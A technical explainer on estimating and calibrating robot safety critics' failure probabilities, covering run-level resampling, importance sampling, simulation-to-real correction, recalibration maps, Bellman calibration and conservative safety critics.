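A robot that sends 50 commands a second produces 1,000 estimates in 20 seconds, but these are not 1,000 independent tests. Suppose an engineer records the first 1,000 time steps of 20 runs, and two of the runs later end in a fall. If the failure event is a fall before the end of the run, all the steps in one run have the same outcome. Counting steps gives 2,000 failures in 20,000 cases and an interval for the failure rate from 9.6% to 10.4%, which is far too narrow. Counting runs gives two failures in 20 and an interval from 1.2% to 31.7%, which correctly reflects the uncertainty.

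With a shorter deadline, such as a fall within the next second, outcomes vary within a run but remain related. If each of the runs contributes m cases and the correlation between two outcomes from the same run is ρ, the effective number of independent cases is about

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the 20,000 steps to about 390 effective cases.

The standard tools don't automatically adjust for dependence between cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their uncertainty bands assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* calculates its error bounds by resampling individual cases within each group, which understates the uncertainty if many cases come from the same drive.

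Resampling whole runs largely accounts for the dependence between time steps in the same run. From 200 test runs, the engineer draws 200 at random with replacement, keeping all the time steps of each selected run, and recalculates the gap between the failure rate and the mean estimate in every group. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of each group's gaps form its interval. Statisticians call this a cluster bootstrap, which is unrelated to the bootstrapping used to train critics. It is unreliable when only a few runs failed. If none failed, every resample has a failure rate of zero and the bootstrap interval for that rate has no width, so the exact interval for whole runs is the better choice.

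Taking one random time step from each run, as in the 2,000 walks, is simpler and makes the cases independent, but it discards data. It also gives long and short runs equal weight. Failed runs tend to be short, so this failure rate can differ from the rate over all time steps, and the engineer has to decide which average the critic should match.

### Restarting from a saved state

A reliability diagram tests the critic's predictions on average over many situations. In a simulator, an engineer can also test the prediction for a single state. The engineer saves the complete state, including the controller's memory, and restarts from it many times with new random pushes and sensor noise. The fraction of restarts that fail estimates the failure probability from that state.

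With 200 restarts from each state, chance shifts a failure rate of 5% by about 1.5 percentage points. A critic that assigns a failure probability of 0.05 to every turn would pass the ordinary check in the building with wet and dry floors, but restarts would reveal that some states fail 1% of the time and others 21%. Giving these states the same estimate isn't an error if the critic's sensors can't detect water.

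Restarts are an inefficient way to measure a group average. In the same building, one run from each of 1,000 turns gives the average failure rate with a standard error of 0.007. Making 100 runs from each of ten turns instead raises the standard error to 0.026, because ten turns can easily include too many wet floors or none.

Engineers can rarely run this test exactly on hardware, but they can come close with a stationary arm about to pick up an object. Badithela and colleagues report that repeated trials from one starting position still differ, partly because of lighting and small errors in placing the object. The measured failure rate therefore applies to a small range of starting conditions.

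### Simulating rare failures

The precision of a measured failure rate depends mainly on the number of failures observed. With 100 failures, the relative error is about 10%. If one run in 10,000 fails, observing 100 failures takes about a million runs. Direct sampling is often impractical for this reason, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024).

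Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let p(τ) be the probability of a run τ under normal conditions and g(τ) its probability under the altered ones. Each of the N simulated runs has an outcome F, which is 1 for a failure, and a weight w:

w = p(τ) / g(τ)

failure probability ≈ (1/N) · Σ w · F

Suppose one run in 1,000 includes a strong push, and half of those runs end in a fall, so the true failure probability is 0.0005. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the engineer would see no falls 61% of the time. If the simulator instead adds a strong push to half the runs, each pushed run has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. About 250 of the 1,000 runs then fail, and the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005. Its relative error is about 5%, and matching that precision would take about 670,000 ordinary runs. To check a group of estimates, the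 engineer divides the total weight of the group's failed cases by the total weight of all its cases.

The method fails badly when the altered simulator makes one type of failure too rare. Suppose another 0.2% of runs meet a patch of ice and always end in a fall, which raises the true probability to 0.0025. The engineer, thinking only of pushes, has made ice a hundred times rarer in the simulator than it really is. A batch of 1,000 runs then contains no ice 98% of the time, and the estimate is about 0.0005, a fifth of the true value. These results vary little, so their spread doesn't reveal the error. In the other 2% of batches, one run with a weight of 100 usually raises the estimate to about 0.10, or 40 times the true value. The estimates are right on average only if the simulator sometimes produces ice.

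*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) argues that efficient estimation often needs a set of altered conditions that covers several kinds of failure. Estimation is harder for long runs because each run's importance weight is a product of likelihood ratios, one for each altered step. The ratios average 1, but if the average of their squares is 1.05, the average squared weight after 200 steps is about 17,000, and a few runs make up most of the weighted sum. Delecki and colleagues adapt the alterations to the current state of the system. In tests on four sequential systems, their method was more accurate than direct sampling and earlier importance sampling methods.

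Adaptive stress testing searches for failures without estimating how common they are. A learning algorithm controls parts of the environment, such as a pedestrian's movements or a sensor's errors, and searches for ways to make the system fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the problem as finding the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) notes that in many domains some sequence of events can almost always produce a failure. Likelihood matters because some of these failures, such as a crash caused by a pedestrian running straight at a car, reveal little about the car.

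The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all sequences that end in failure, so it may be far larger than the probability of the one sequence that stress testing finds. A single failure from a state rated at 0.001 doesn't refute the critic, since one run in 1,000 should fail there. Engineers can use stress testing to find suspicious situations, then test them with repeated restarts. It can also reveal conditions such as ice that importance sampling would otherwise neglect.

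### Combining simulated and real trials

All these techniques measure failure rates in the simulator, and the real robot may fail more or less often. Since 2025, several groups have developed ways to combine many cheap simulated trials with a few real ones. Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, recreates each real trial in simulation. It then adds the average difference between the paired outcomes to the average of a large set of extra simulations:

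estimate = average of (real − simulated) over the pairs + average of the extra simulations

For example, suppose 4% of 5,000 extra simulated runs fail. In 100 paired runs, the real robot fails nine times and the simulated one five times. The correction is 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, and adding it to the simulated rate of 0.04 gives an estimated real failure rate of 0.08. On average, the correction cancels the simulator's bias, whatever its size.

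Combining the simulated and real trials gives a more precise estimate than the real trials alone only if the simulated and real robots tend to fail in the same trials. If four of the simulator's five failures occur in trials where the real robot also fails, the standard error is 0.024, compared with 0.029 for the 100 real trials alone. If none do, it is 0.037, even though the simulator's overall failure rate is the same.

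Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They scored each trial from 0 to 1 to account for partial success. With 60 real objects and 700 extra simulated ones, SureSim reduced the average width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160, which saved more than a quarter of the hardware trials. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. In another test, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulations gave no benefit. Even when the correlation is high, extra simulations eventually stop helping because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the real trials.

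*Sim2Val* (2025) uses paired simulator outputs in a related way and tests the method on driving and a quadruped. Badithela and colleagues object that its confidence intervals have no guarantee when there are few real trials. In their experiment, the intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulations.

Exact pairing is often impossible because nobody knows precisely where the objects were. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for pairing by training a network to predict a real trial's outcome from its starting conditions. For a block-stacking arm, they trained the network on 5,000 simulated runs and then on 100 real ones. They averaged its predictions over 200 photographs of real starting positions, then corrected that average using real outcomes the network hadn't trained on. The correction is the average gap between outcome and prediction, which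 is also what a reliability check measures when it puts all predictions in one group.

Their largest gain, a 38.4% reduction in variance, is equivalent to running about 1.6 times as many trials. It comes from a driving study in which a detailed simulation stood in for the real world. The photographs and real trials must come from the conditions of use. The intervals rely on a bell-curve approximation that is poor when only a few trials fail.

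Some groups replace the physics simulator with a world model, a network that predicts future camera images from the robot's actions. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found that pretrained world models tended to underestimate how often policies succeed, which would make a calibrated critic look too optimistic. After further training on real data from the tasks, predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.87 with real ones. A high correlation suggests that the model ranks policies well, but it would be unchanged if every predicted success rate were 20 percentage points too low. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore calls for world models that match real outcomes as well as produce realistic images.

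These methods estimate one average for the whole test, while calibration concerns the failure rate at each level of estimated risk. An engineer could apply the correction to each group separately, but if 60 real trials were distributed like the 2,000 simulated walks, only about two would fall in the group with the highest estimates. Luo and colleagues leave estimates for particular conditions and for rare severe outcomes to future work.

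## Correcting a trained critic's probabilities

An engineer who finds that a critic's estimates don't match observed failure rates can often correct them without retraining the network. In recalibration, the engineer uses data held out from training to fit a function g that maps the critic's output q to a better probability, then gives the controller g(q) instead of q. Because g only maps one number to another, fitting it takes far less data than training a neural network.

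Completed runs with known outcomes are the best data for correcting a trained critic's probabilities. If an engineer has only single transitions, a newer method compares each estimate with its one-step target rather than with a final outcome.

### Four maps from estimates to failure rates

Two common maps work on the logit of the estimate q, which is the logarithm of its odds, z = log(q / (1 − q)). Estimates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 have logits of 0, −2.2 and −4.6, respectively. The sigmoid function σ converts a logit back to a probability.

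temperature scaling: g(q) = σ(z / T)

Platt scaling: g(q) = σ(a · z + b)

A temperature T above 1 moves every estimate towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. Platt scaling, which dates from a 1999 paper on turning a classifier's scores into probabilities, can also add a constant b to all the logits. For both methods, the engineer chooses the values that give the lowest logarithmic score on the held-out runs.

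Histogram binning groups the held-out runs by the critic's estimate and uses each group's observed failure rate as the corrected probability. Isotonic regression does the same but merges neighbouring groups wherever the failure rate falls as the estimate rises.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 held-out runs, and the critic gives only five different estimates, each for 200 runs. The last four columns show what each map would output.

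| Critic's estimate | Failures in 200 runs | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 18 | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 48 | 0.335 | 0.233 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | 96 | 0.665 | 0.472 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The uncorrected critic understates low risks and overstates high ones. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 would allow actions rated 0.04, although 9% of those runs fail. All four maps raise that estimate above the threshold.

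Temperature scaling does badly in the rest of the table. The critic predicts 230 failures in total, but 182 happened. The best temperature, 1.24, increases the prediction to 248, because a temperature that raises the low estimates towards 0.5 cannot lower the estimate of 0.30. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction for a trained classifier. That may be good advice for a network that picks one of many labels and is too sure of its choice, but when failures are rare, a safety critic's errors have no reason to be symmetrical around 0.5. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses temperature scaling for images and Platt scaling for programs that pass or fail a test, and the second task is closer to a safety critic's.

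Platt scaling fits this critic with a = 0.64 and b = −0.65, and the corrected probabilities sum to the 182 observed failures. Platt scaling can also correct for a training set with too many failures, which temperature scaling cannot do. If failures were overweighted by a factor of k, the correction divides the odds by k, which is the same as setting a to 1 and b to −log k. For k = 99, b is −4.6.

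Platt scaling can be wrong in the middle of the range because it has only two parameters. It predicts about 23 failures among the runs rated at 0.10, but only 14 occurred, a difference near the edge of what chance would explain. Histogram binning reproduces every observed rate, including those that are probably due to chance. It gives the runs rated at 0.04 a higher risk than those rated at 0.10 because the first group had 18 failures and the second had 14. Isotonic regression treats this reversal as noise and gives both groups their combined rate, 32 failures in 400 runs.

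The choice between these methods depends mostly on how many failures the held-out data contains. If the estimates are low and the engineer fixes a at 1 and fits only b, 16 failures are enough to determine the odds to within a factor of about 1.6. Histogram binning would divide those 16 failures among its groups. Both histogram binning and isotonic regression also output exactly 0 for a group with no failures, even though 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 1%. An engineer who uses either should replace those zeros, for example with the group's upper confidence limit.

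The engineer needs a third set of runs to test the corrected critic. Histogram binning always has a calibration error of zero on the data used to fit it, because each output is the failure rate of its own group. The engineer should also keep each run within a single set, since neighbouring time steps from one run are nearly identical.

### Why a map can't improve the ranking

Temperature scaling is an increasing map, and so is Platt scaling when a is positive, so neither changes the order of the critic's estimates. If we pair each failed run with each successful one, the share of pairs that the critic orders correctly therefore stays the same. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair, but it creates ties. Histogram binning can reverse the order of whole groups, as it did in the table, but it can't separate two situations that had the same estimate.

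Applying an increasing map to the estimates has the same effect on a single-threshold filter as changing its threshold. In the example, comparing the Platt-scaled estimate with 0.05 blocks exactly the same actions as comparing the original estimate with 0.027. An engineer might have found 0.027 by trial and error. With recalibrated estimates, the owner can instead calculate the threshold from how much worse a failure is than a handover, and can change it later without tuning again. Recalibration more directly affects controllers that use the estimate itself, such as those that multiply the policy's probabilities by the estimated chance of safety.

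If a critic gives the same estimate for turns on dry and wet floors, no map of that estimate can separate them. With a moisture sensor, the engineer can fit a separate map for each type of floor. This changes the ranking, because the sensor adds information that the critic's output doesn't contain.

The map can take any score that rises with danger, not only a probability, so an engineer can recalibrate a barrier score, the relative safety score from EigenSafe, or a discounted value. The labels determine which probability the map outputs, so a new deadline or policy requires a new map.

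### Two studies of camera-controlled vehicles

Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin tried this on safety predictors in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023), using a simulated racing car and a simulated cart that balances a pole. Both systems choose their actions from camera images. The car is safe while it is on the track, and the cart is safe while its pole leans no more than 6 degrees. Each predictor estimates the chance that the system will be safe at a particular future step. A car that leaves the track and returns before that step counts as safe, so the estimate isn't the chance of staying safe throughout.

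Some predictors predict a safety label directly from images, while the others first forecast future camera images and then label those. For the racing car, the researchers collected 240,000 samples for training and 60,000 each for fitting the recalibration maps, computing error bounds and final testing. For the cart, they collected 90,000 for each purpose. They tried seven recalibration methods, including the four in the table above, and kept whichever had the lowest calibration error on the fitting data. Isotonic regression worked best for the racing car, and a method that averages several nearly isotonic maps worked best for the cart.

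In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin added newer network designs and a physical test on the Donkey Car, a small vehicle that drives by camera on a two-lane track. The car counts as safe in the right-hand lane and unsafe once it crosses the lane boundary. Labelling just over 10,000 images by hand for this test took 5 to 10 hours. The table shows the expected calibration error for some of the predictors in the two studies.

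| System | Predictor | Steps ahead | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | Recurrent network | 20 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Racing car | Recurrent network | 200 | 0.251 | 0.018 |
| Cart and pole | Image network | 27 | 0.492 | 0.006 |
| Donkey Car | Image network | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 |
| Donkey Car | Recurrent forecaster with separate evaluator | 90 | 0.243 | 0.032 |
| Donkey Car | Two-directional recurrent network | 90 | 0.271 | 0.235 |

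In simulation, the corrected errors are small even where the original ones were very large, and they stay small as the horizon grows. The results from physical tests are uneven. A map fitted to plenty of data from the same conditions as the test should leave little error, whichever network produced the probabilities. An error of 0.235 after correction suggests that the fitting data was too scarce or came from different conditions. Scarcity is a plausible explanation because the Donkey Car had a small fraction of the racing car's data.

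The Brier scores in the 2025 study also give some reason for caution. For one forecasting predictor on the racing car, 180 steps ahead, the calibration error after correction is 0.0007 but the Brier score is 0.2635. Always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25, and a truly calibrated predictor can't score higher than that. Either large errors within the groups cancel out in the grouped calibration error, or one of the two figures is wrong.

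The proportion of failures is a more serious problem. The 2023 study's rebalanced test data contains as many unsafe cases as safe ones. The small errors after correction suggest that the maps fit this artificial mixture, unless the natural mixture was already close to it. If 2% of cases were unsafe in use, a predictor calibrated to the balanced mixture would output a risk of 0.20 for cases whose real risk is about 0.005. The figures therefore show that recalibration can fit a chosen mixture, but not how large the error would be in use. An engineer who knows the natural failure rate could correct for this with the same odds formula that undoes resampling in training. The correction would vary with the horizon, because the natural share of unsafe cases does too.

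The 2025 study mentions balancing only its training data, but three of its racing-car predictors have exactly the same calibration errors as in 2023, both before and after correction. The problem therefore probably affects those results too.

### An error bound for each group

Both studies also attach a margin of error to the corrected estimates, using a form of conformal prediction, which sets a bound from ranked errors on held-out data. The procedure has four steps:

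1. Sort a separate validation set by estimate and cut it into groups of equal size.
2. From one group, draw N cases at random with replacement, and compute the gap between their average estimate and the fraction that were safe.
3. Repeat the draw M times and rank the M gaps from smallest to largest.
4. Take the gap at position (M + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, as the group's bound c.

With 99 draws, c is the 95th smallest gap. The predictor then reports its estimate plus or minus c. For another draw of N cases from the same group, the gap would be at most c with at least 95% probability.

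This guarantee applies only to the average of a group, not to individual estimates. Errors within a group can cancel, so even with a small bound, the critic can underestimate the failure probability for a car entering a bend that is riskier than the rest of its group.

According to the 2023 study, the guarantee also holds only relative to the validation data. Resampling the stored cases can't reveal a failure they don't contain. Suppose a group has 100 cases, an average risk estimate of 0.01, and no failures. Every resample then has a gap of about 0.01 between the estimated and observed risk, and the reported range for the risk is about 0 to 0.02. But with a true risk of 0.03, a group of 100 would have no failures about one time in twenty. An exact binomial interval for the same group extends to at least 0.03 because it allows for failures the sample missed.

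In the 2025 study, the bounds contained the observed gap on the test data 96% of the time for the racing car and the cart, and 99% for the Donkey Car. But they are wide for safety purposes. The average bound for the racing car was 0.09, so a risk estimate of 0.05 would mean a risk anywhere from 0 to 0.14. One forecasting predictor in the 2023 study had a calibration error of only 0.001 after correction, but its intervals for predictions 200 steps ahead had an average width of 0.41.

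### Robots that follow written instructions

Researchers have recently applied the same maps to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot commands. The probabilities in these studies are for task success, so a low estimate may only mean that the robot will probably fail to pick up a cup. It doesn't indicate how likely the robot is to hurt someone.

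In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) study four models that build each command from tokens, as a language model builds a sentence. In OpenVLA, one of the four, each token sets one dimension of the movement, such as wrist rotation or gripper opening. The model assigns a probability to every token it chooses, and Zollo and Zemel use the average of these probabilities as its confidence that it will complete the task. They mostly take this average before the robot first moves, when there is still time to ask a person for help.

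These numbers measure how sure the model is of its next movement, and the model was not trained to make them predict success. Zollo and Zemel treat them as a proxy whose calibration has to be tested. A model in a familiar situation is likely both to be sure of its movement and to finish the task, so the link is plausible, but a model can also be very sure of a movement that doesn't help complete the task.

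They found that some dimensions were systematically overconfident and others underconfident. Dimensions also differ in how often they are used: nearly all demonstrations include opening or closing the gripper, while fewer include rotating the wrist. They therefore used action-wise Platt scaling, which fits a separate scale and shift for each dimension and then averages the results. Unlike an ordinary map applied to the overall average, this can change how situations are ranked. Suppose the token probabilities are 0.9 for the wrist and 0.5 for the gripper in one situation, and the reverse in another. The average is 0.7 in both, so an ordinary map gives them the same chance of success. Action-wise scaling can give a higher chance to the first situation, where the model is surer about the wrist.

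Their second remedy varies the instruction instead of adjusting the network's outputs. Another language model rewrites "pick up the coffee cup" in several ways, such as "grab the mug", and the robot's model computes a confidence for each version. The average is the final estimate, but the robot still acts on the original wording. Zollo and Zemel report that this consistently reduced calibration error across models and tasks. All their tests were in simulation, and they say much more work is needed before applying the findings to physical robots.

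Their Platt scaling applies the scale and shift to the confidence itself, not to its logit, which would matter in a safety critic. With a scale of 6 and a shift of −4, for example, risk estimates of 0.001 and 0.01 become 0.018 and 0.019, so a tenfold difference in risk almost disappears. Applied to the logit, a scale of 1 and a shift of 0 leave every estimate unchanged, so the map can preserve small probabilities that are already right.

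Many newer robot models use flow matching, which generates a continuous movement without choosing tokens, so there are no token probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gets a score for such models by measuring how familiar each situation is. It labels every step from a set of successful demonstrations with a random string of +1s and −1s, then trains a small network to predict these labels from the robot model's internal features. If a situation appears once, the network can learn its label exactly. If it appears n times, each with its own random label, the best prediction is the average of those labels. This average is close to zero because the +1s and −1s mostly cancel, and the average squared size of each entry is 1/n. A large output therefore means that successful demonstrations rarely passed through anything similar.

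The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign when the arm should already be lifting the object. Huang and colleagues combine the scores from the steps so far, then convert the result to a probability of success using Platt scaling, the only stage that uses failed runs.

That division suits robots well, because failed runs are scarce and expensive and Platt scaling has only two parameters to fit. The approach assumes, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, that more familiar situations are more likely to end in success. An unusual but harmless arrangement of objects will therefore get a bad score, and Platt scaling can't correct it without changing every other case with the same score. On the LIBERO benchmark, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, they report better confidence estimates than the alternatives they tried produced.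 Handing control to an expert when confidence was low also raised the success rate compared with never intervening. This shows that the handovers were useful, but not that the estimates were calibrated, because any sensible ranking of risky runs could have produced a gain.

### Correcting the critic from single transitions

All of these maps need runs with a known ending. An engineer may instead have a large store of single transitions, many of them from earlier policies. In a 2025 paper, van der Laan and Kallus developed a way to recalibrate a value function from such data. Their method compares estimates with the one-step targets that temporal-difference training uses, but only on average.

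Let Y be this target, with a value of 0 if the run ends safely. The Bellman equation requires the average target to equal the estimate in every single state. Bellman calibration requires this only among all the states that share an estimate:

E[Y | v(S) = p] = p, for every estimate p

Here v(S) is the estimate for state S, and the average is taken with the robot following the policy of interest. The true value function meets this condition because it satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere. Other functions can meet it too, since errors in different states may cancel. Van der Laan and Kallus call it a minimal requirement, not a guarantee of accuracy.

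They prove a bound that relates the condition to accuracy:

error(v) ≤ [√C / (1 − γ)] · [Cal(v) + Ref(v)]

The error on the left is the root-mean-square difference between the estimates and the true values. Cal(v) is the root-mean-square difference between the estimates and the average targets in their groups, so it is zero under Bellman calibration. Ref(v), the refinement error, is the error that would remain after applying the best possible map from the old estimates to new ones. The factor C reflects how far future states drift from those in the data and equals 1 if the mix of states stays the same over time.

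Recalibration can reduce Cal(v) but not Ref(v). The bound is loose for safety critics. When γ = 0.99, it multiplies Cal(v) + Ref(v) by at least 100. Discounted failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if that sum is less than 0.01. When γ = 1, there is no bound.

In iterated Bellman calibration, the engineer groups the transitions by their original estimates and replaces each group's estimate with the group's average target. The targets include the old estimates of the next states, so the engineer recomputes the targets with the new estimates and repeats until the estimates converge.

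Suppose a critic's training stopped too early, and it outputs 0.02 for ordinary situations and 0.20 for stumbles. From an ordinary situation, 85% of transitions lead to another ordinary one, 5% lead to a stumble, and 10% end the run safely. From a stumble, 50% lead back to an ordinary situation, 30% lead to another stumble, and 20% end in a fall. Without discounting, the first round gives

ordinary: 0.85 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.027

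stumble: 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.27

The second round gives 0.036 and 0.295, and further rounds settle at 0.125 and 0.375. The engineer has in effect finished the interrupted training by learning two numbers instead of a whole network.

Transitions from an older policy need an adjustment, because the average target has to describe the current policy. One option is to weight each transition, as in importance sampling, by the current policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The other is to learn a model that predicts the average target for each state and action. Van der Laan and Kallus combine the two so that the group averages are right if either the weights or the model is right.

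The weights are hard to estimate when the two policies behave very differently over long periods. A follow-up paper, *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026), recalibrates related weights, which compare how often the two policies reach a given state and action. It fits an increasing map that corrects the weights' size without reversing their order.

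Choosing the number of groups involves the same tradeoff as in ordinary histogram binning. The 2025 paper suggests roughly the cube root of the number of transitions, or about 20 groups for 8,000 transitions. Isotonic regression can choose the groups automatically, but if they change between rounds, the paper's guarantee on value error no longer applies. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore recommend a hybrid that runs isotonic regression once to choose the groups and then keeps them fixed.

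### Tests with rewards

van der Laan and Kallus first tested the method on simulated problems with a known error of scale. When they stopped training after four rounds, recalibration reduced the mean squared error of the values by about 22%. In another test, they trained on 2,000 samples and then changed the rewards. A map fitted to only 100 new samples reduced the error by 37%. An engineer could use the same approach to adapt a critic from simulation to hardware with a small batch of real data. But this test was favourable to the method, because the new rewards were a simple linear function of the old ones.

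A harder test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with stored data and 11 policies to evaluate. For each policy, the stored runs were split at random 20 times, with 60% for training the value network, 20% for fitting the map and 20% for testing, which gave 220 trained networks. The test recalibrated values of state-action pairs, the same type of input that many safety critics use, and so avoided the need for weights.

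The hybrid method reduced the Bellman calibration error to 0.79 of its original value as measured by one estimator and 0.77 as measured by another. The mean squared gap between single estimates and their targets (1.002 times the original) and the error in each policy's estimated overall return (0.978 times) barely changed. Linear maps and plain isotonic regression, which are simpler, could both make the Bellman measures worse. This fits the theory, since its guarantees cover maps with fixed groups.

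These networks predicted rewards rather than failures, and nobody compared their outputs with failure rates. The Hopper results are evidence that the method makes estimates more consistent with their own one-step targets. This consistency may also bring failure probabilities closer to observed frequencies, depending on which states share an estimate.

### When one-step targets agree and outcomes don't

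In a simple example, three states, A, C and D, are equally common in the data. The robot always moves from A to C, always fails from C, and always finishes safely from D. The critic estimates a failure probability of 0.5 for each state, and there is no discounting.

| State | What happens next | One-step target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Moves to C | 0.5 | Failure |
| C | Fails | 1 | Failure |
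| D | Finishes safely | 0 | No failure |
| Average | | 0.5 | Failure in two thirds of cases |

The average target equals the estimate, so the critic is perfectly Bellman calibrated. But two thirds of the cases it rates at 0.5 end in failure. Iterated Bellman calibration would leave the estimate at 0.5, while histogram binning on outcomes would raise it to 0.67.

The error comes from A's target, which is the critic's estimate for C. That estimate averages over a group with mixed risks, but the robot always moves from A to C, one of the most dangerous members of the group, so the target is too low. The earlier example with ordinary situations and stumbles avoids this error only if all stumbles are alike. If the robot tends to go from mild stumbles to severe ones, and the critic gives both the same estimate, the corrected probabilities will be too low.

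Discounting doesn't solve the problem. With γ at 0.99, a constant estimate of 0.4975 is Bellman calibrated, but the true discounted values average 0.663. This is consistent with the bound, because using one estimate for three such different states leaves a large refinement error.

The two kinds of calibration can also conflict. Suppose an engineer has already used outcomes to set the estimate for all three states to 0.67, which is right on average. The one-step targets are then 0.67, 1 and 0, which average 0.56. One round of Bellman calibration would lower the estimate to 0.56, the next would lower it to 0.52, and further rounds would return it to 0.5. An engineer who uses both methods should therefore correct from transitions first and from outcomes last.

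Longer targets help when there are too few complete runs. A two-step target follows the robot from A through C to the failure, so the targets for the three states are 1, 1 and 0, and their average is the correct two thirds. The further a target follows the recorded run, the more it depends on real outcomes and the less on the critic's own estimates. But longer targets require longer stretches of data from the current policy, or weights that correct for every action along the way.

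## Deliberately cautious estimates and conformal guarantees

Recalibration tries to remove errors in both directions. A designer who worries mainly about missed dangers can settle for one-sided calibration, which allows estimates to be too high but not too low:

P(F = 1 | q(X) = p) ≤ p, for every estimate p

At most 10% of turns rated 0.10 may then end in a fall. That is enough for a threshold of 0.10 to keep the failure rate among allowed turns at or below 0.10.

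The case for caution is that underestimating risk and overestimating it lead to different losses. In the earlier example, a fall has a loss of 9, an unnecessary handover has a loss of 1, and the threshold is 0.10. If a turn has a true risk of 0.20 and the critic outputs 0.05, the filter allows it, and the expected loss is 1.8 instead of 0.8. If the true risk is 0.05 and the critic outputs 0.20, the filter blocks the turn, and the expected loss is 0.95 instead of 0.45. Both estimates are wrong by 0.15, but the underestimate adds twice as much expected loss.

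The case against cautious estimates is that the threshold already accounts for the greater loss from a fall, so a designer who also inflates accurate estimates counts that loss twice. If a critic doubles every estimate, a turn with a true risk of 0.06 gets 0.12, and the filter blocks it at an expected loss of 0.94, compared with 0.54 for allowing it. One-sided calibration doesn't limit the inflation, so a critic that outputs 1 for every action satisfies the condition, and its filter blocks every action.

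Uneven caution can make the filter choose the more dangerous action. Suppose a stumbling robot can take two steps, both with estimated risks above the threshold, and the filter picks the one with the lower estimate. The first step has a true risk of 0.05, but the critic outputs 0.40 because it has little data on such steps. The second has a true risk of 0.15 and an estimate of 0.20. Both estimates satisfy the one-sided condition, but the filter chooses the second step, which is three times as dangerous.

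An engineer with enough completed runs can control how much caution to add by replacing the estimates in each group with the upper confidence limit of that group's failure rate. For a group with 18 failures in 200 runs, the one-sided 95% limit is about 0.13, above the observed rate of 0.09. With 1,800 failures in 20,000 runs, the limit would be only 0.093, so the added caution shrinks with more runs.

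### Conservative Safety Critics

A critic can also learn to be cautious during training, before anyone has enough runs to correct it. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, introduced this approach for robots that learn by trial and error. They adapted conservative Q-learning, a method that keeps a reward critic from overrating actions missing from its data, and reversed the sign so that the safety critic overrates risk instead. The training loss is

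½ · E_data[(Q(s,a) − target)²] + α · (E_data[Q(s,a)] − E_policy[Q(s,a)])

The first part of the loss is the usual squared gap between the estimate and its one-step target. In the second part, E_data averages over the recorded actions and E_policy over actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. Minimising the loss therefore pushes estimates down for recorded actions and up for the policy's actions. These effects largely cancel for actions common in both the data and the policy. For an action that the policy favours but the data lacks, little offsets the upward push, because there is no recorded target for that action.

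The size of the effect follows from the loss if the critic can set every value separately. Let β(a|s) be the share of recorded actions in state s that were a, and π(a|s) the probability that the policy picks a. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

Q(s,a) = target + α · [π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1]

Suppose careful steps make up 90% of the records and lunges 10%, the policy now picks each half the time, and both have a target of 0.10. With α at 0.05, the estimate is 0.30 for the lunge and 0.078 for the careful step. The average over the policy's choices is 0.19, so the critic is cautious on average. But its estimate for the careful step is below the target, so the added term doesn't produce one-sided calibration for each action. The average over the recorded actions is exactly 0.10, so an engineer who checked only that average would not detect the caution.

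Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper limit on the failure probability after each policy update. It holds with high probability if the update solves their constrained optimisation problem:

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here χ is the failure probability that the designer allows, and ζ is the error from measuring the old policy's failure rate in a finite number of episodes. An action's extra risk is how much riskier it is than the old policy's average in the same state. Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates this extra risk on average, and ε_C is the largest average extra risk, in any state, of the new policy's actions. The number δ limits how far one update can change the policy.

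With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C. If the new policy adds 0.001 to the risk in some state, the term is 1.4, and the limit is above 1 unless the critic's overestimation cancels it. An overestimate Δ of 0.014 would cancel the term, but an engineer can learn Δ only by comparing the critic with the real risks, and the theorem was meant to make that calibration check less necessary.

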